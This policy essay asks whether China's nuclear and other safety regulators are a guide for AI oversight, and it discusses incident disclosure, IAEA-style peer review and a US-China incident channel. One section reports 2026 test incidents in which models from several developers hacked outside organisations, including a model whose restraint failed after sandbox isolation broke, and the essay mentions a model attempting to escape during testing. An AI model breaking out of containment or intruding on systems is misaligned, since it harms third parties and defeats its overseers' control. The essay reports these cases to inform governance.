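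Private ownership of AI developers is arguably an advantage for their regulator. The heads of state nuclear companies can have the same official rank as the head of the NNSA, but the founder of an AI start-up has no such rank. The CAC, the main AI regulator, fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan in 2022 over its handling of data, roughly 1,600 times the maximum fine for building a nuclear facility without permission. But there are more AI developers to watch than nuclear companies, they compete fiercely, and a training run is much easier to hide than a reactor.

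The CAC would also find it harder to check what developers tell it. The NNSA can have its support centre recalculate a company's accident analysis. The CAC can stop a release but mostly examines content, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which can test for dangerous capabilities, has no power to block a model. The United States has a similar problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions, and that an evaluation process begun by executive order in June 2026 is voluntary.

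### Would another Chinese industry be a better guide?

The Taishan fuel damage was a single incident at a reactor with an unusual design and unusual owners, so it is weak evidence about Chinese regulators in general. Comparisons with other industries give mixed results.

Aviation is the most encouraging example. Chinese airlines had several deadly crashes in the 1990s and early 2000s, but between August 2010 and March 2022 they had no fatal passenger crash, even though traffic grew enormously. In March 2019 the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the US Federal Aviation Administration did. The decision was right, though it is easier to be strict with a foreign manufacturer.

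The CAAC has been much less open about its own worst recent accident. In March 2022 a China Eastern airliner crashed, killing all 132 people on board. American investigators took part because Boeing had built the aircraft. That May, the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials thought someone in the cockpit had deliberately put the plane into a dive. Three years after the crash, the CAAC had not published a final report. As at Taishan, the most informative early account came from people abroad who had access to the technical data.

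High-speed rail shows how much the state will change after a disaster. In July 2011 two trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people, and workers buried part of the wreckage at the site. Chinese internet users were furious. The cabinet suspended approvals of new railway projects, as it had done for reactors that March, and its investigators blamed flawed signalling equipment and bad management. In 2013 the government abolished the railway ministry, which had both run and regulated the trains. The high-speed network has since grown several times larger without another crash on that scale.

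Food safety is the most worrying comparison. In 2008 milk powder contaminated with melamine, an industrial chemical, made about 300,000 children ill and killed at least six. Suppliers had added melamine to watered-down milk because it is rich in nitrogen, which the usual protein test measured. Fonterra, the New Zealand part-owner of the dairy company Sanlu, learned of the problem in early August and pressed for a public recall, but local officials refused. The public found out in September, after New Zealand's government contacted Beijing.

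AI resembles the food industry in that private companies compete hard and a product can pass its tests without being safe. But close supervision is more feasible in AI, which has only a handful of leading developers, than in China's dairy industry, which depended on huge numbers of small farmers and middlemen. Nuclear power, aviation and rail, which all have good recent safety records, are each run by a few large, mostly state-owned companies using standard machines. That structure may have contributed to their safety as much as anything their regulators did.

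The other industries give more support to the point about disclosure. In the Taishan, China Eastern and Sanlu cases, a foreign partner had inside knowledge that got out through a foreign government or the foreign press.

### How American developers' incidents became public

American AI developers had their own run of bad news in 2026, and much of it also arrived through outsiders.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, disclosed an intrusion that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It did not know whose agent had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By the end of the month, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report with OpenAI's help, while OpenAI had added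 seven bullet points to its announcement and promised more, according to Fortune (2026). The victim at first disclosed more than the developer, much as EDF explained the Taishan fuel damage before the Chinese authorities did.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 test runs for similar problems. Anthropic found that three of its models had compromised three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and disclosed this on 30 July. Five days later Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests of Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) records.

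According to another Fortune (2026) article, the news site The Information first reported that a Meta model had broken into a company, and Meta then confirmed the report. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) notes that configuration errors had connected Meta's and Anthropic's models to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agent reached it by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. According to Willison (2026), the outside testing company Irregular was involved in incidents at all four developers.

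Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January. The company's first search missed the relevant logs, and it found them in August while gathering records for METR, an American group that evaluates AI models. The public learned of the incident about eight months after it happened, roughly the same delay as with the suspected leak at Taishan. But EDF had known of a possible leak all along, while Anthropic says it didn't know about the incident until August.

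These cases make it hard to treat learning of an incident from outsiders as a sign of Chinese secrecy in particular. Anthropic and the NNSA differed more in what they disclosed afterwards. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 log and withdrew its July suggestion that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models. It also gave METR wide access to its records and let employees share confidential information with the group. The NNSA has still not published the old and new gas limits for Taishan 1. But Anthropic chose to be this open, and another company that found the same logs could have kept quiet.

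### Predictions that could turn out wrong

If the nuclear record is a useful guide to AI in China, several things should happen over the next few years.

China will probably adopt foreign rules on frontier AI once detailed ones exist. If an international body published tests for dangerous capabilities, a Chinese version would probably follow within about five years, the time the NNSA took to draft its latest operating code from the IAEA's, though much sooner would be better. This prediction would be wrong if China ignored the tests or adopted their principles without any pass marks. China didn't wait for foreign rules before regulating political content, and it brought in binding rules for generative AI in 2023, a year before the European Union's AI Act came into force. It may therefore borrow rules mainly for risks that its leaders haven't already made a priority.

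Existing ministries and Party bodies will probably keep the job of supervising AI. Like the NNSA, the aviation and railway regulators sit inside a ministry, the transport ministry. The planned AI law will be the main test of this prediction, and a separate safety agency with its own budget would prove it wrong. But anyone familiar with Chinese government would probably predict the same thing without knowing about reactors, so a correct prediction would be only weak evidence that the nuclear comparison is useful.

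If AI oversight follows the nuclear pattern, the CAC's staff will probably grow more slowly than its work, as the NNSA's has since 2016. There seem to be no public figures on how many people review AI models, but longer waits for approval would be a sign of strain, as would officials relying more on tests that developers commission themselves. The CAC could avoid the problem by hiring quickly or by automating much of the testing, which is easier to do for AI than for nuclear power.

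If China oversees AI as it has overseen nuclear power, the public will probably first hear of a serious incident at a Chinese developer from a victim, a foreign tester or a journalist. The August 2026 warning about the Chinese model Kimi K3 fits this pattern because it came from abroad. But the American cases fit it too. A stricter and more useful prediction is that, after the first report, the Chinese authorities will probably say the problem is under control without publishing the test results or their reasons for letting the model stay in use. A detailed public investigation by the CAC would count strongly against the nuclear comparison.

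### Who could play the French partner's part?

EDF and Framatome had readings from inside the plant and a reason to care about them, because France was building the same kind of reactor. No outsider has quite that position at a Chinese AI company. The Dutch investment company Prosus owns a large share of Tencent, but a financial investor is unlikely to see safety test results.

Published model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the best substitute so far. Anyone abroad can download an open Chinese model and test it for months without asking permission. In that respect a foreign laboratory is better off than EDF was at Taishan. But outsiders can't learn from the weights what happened during training, what the developer's own tests found or what a more advanced unreleased model can do. They would also lose this check if companies stopped publishing their best models, whether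 for profit or because Beijing's proposed export controls discouraged it.

Foreign testers could learn more if developers gave them early access, as Anthropic does with Britain's AI Security Institute. But a Chinese company would have good reason to hesitate, because sharing an unreleased model with foreigners could look dangerous after Beijing's reported investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot over their data. American export rules might also be an obstacle, as they were when Framatome wanted to help Taishan.

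Joint research is easier to arrange. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work on the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), with contributors from companies including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. Such projects help researchers get to know each other, so a worried engineer might know whom to call, but they don't normally give anyone access to a company's internal records.

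### Peer review on the nuclear pattern

The Beijing-based World Internet Conference proposes a global AI platform under the United Nations that could draw on the peer reviews of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It cites the nuclear event scale, INES, as a precedent for a common classification of AI risks, and the treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents as a precedent for cross-border reporting on frontier models. But it warns against simply copying older institutions, because AI is more autonomous, changes faster and spreads across more parts of society.

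An AI scale could rate events that cause no harm as INES does, partly by counting the layers of protection that remained. In the Mythos 5 incident, the test environment had failed to isolate the model, and Anthropic had deliberately removed the safeguards it includes in its products. The main remaining layer was the model's own restraint, which also failed, and fifteen outside systems installed the malicious software. Such an event would deserve a fairly high rating even if it did little damage.

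Many other writers want an "IAEA for AI", but they often mean something different from peer review. The IAEA has inspectors who check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and it separately organises the voluntary safety reviews that China has received. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's proposal for a UN-convened agency that would begin with talks between the United States and China and start work by 2028. It also notes that diplomacy moves more slowly than AI and that the industry might capture any such body.

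*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers three common objections. The first is that governments don't agree on the risks as they did when they founded the IAEA in 1957, and the paper replies that international summits and scientific reports are building agreement. The second is that software is harder to track than uranium, which the paper treats as a difference of degree. The third is that the IAEA itself has failed, and the paper replies that most assessments of it are favourable. This last reply is convincing. The second is less convincing for published models, because anyone can copy their files, which isn't possible with nuclear fuel.

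A voluntary review of the regulator, like the IAEA's IRRS missions, would avoid some of these problems. Foreign officials would examine how the CAC tests models and what it does with the results, without needing to see the models. They could also visit a developer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that the IAEA already reviews safety culture through site visits, and cites researchers who argue that similar audits should be common practice for advanced AI.

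The hardest part might be finding reviewers. Dozens of countries regulate reactors, so the IAEA can assemble a team without relying on China's main rivals. Few governments have people who can evaluate a frontier model, and many of those people work for the United States or its allies. The team would also need an agreed standard to compare the CAC with, which doesn't exist yet.

### The incident channel

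Governments have made more progress on incident reporting, through the channel that China and the United States agreed to set up in September 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If that happens, American specialists would get a rare look at how Chinese officials test models for severe risks, and Chinese specialists would get a similar look at American testing.

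Researchers had been asking for something like this for years. In 2024 a Lawfare article suggested adapting the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use a more recent model, the regular talks between the two countries' armed forces on safety at sea. They want officials to agree on definitions, share routine information, notify each other of incidents and review them together afterwards. The joint review is especially valuable, because the French engineers contributed most at that stage after Taishan. Brookings recommends starting small, with frequent meetings between technical experts on how to assess models, and not treating each exchange of information as a concession.

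Sceptics can point to the crisis call that China declined in 2023. ChinaTalk also cites a 2015 agreement against commercial cyber-theft, which was short-lived and unenforceable. Rivalry could also limit what each side is willing to admit. In the week that Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen in November, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent spoke afterwards of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he also said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

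The American cases are a practical answer to the sceptics. Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI had disclosed a problem, and it found three break-ins it hadn't known about. A Chinese developer could do the same after a similar warning from the United States, and vice versa. Both governments would gain from this without trusting each other much.

The usefulness of a warning channel depends heavily on the threshold for sending a warning. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent spoke only of "serious incidents". The Taishan fuel damage stayed below even Hong Kong's low notification threshold for months. If the AI channel covers only serious incidents, a model's failed attempt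 to escape during a test could easily go unreported, even though a warning would be most useful at that point.
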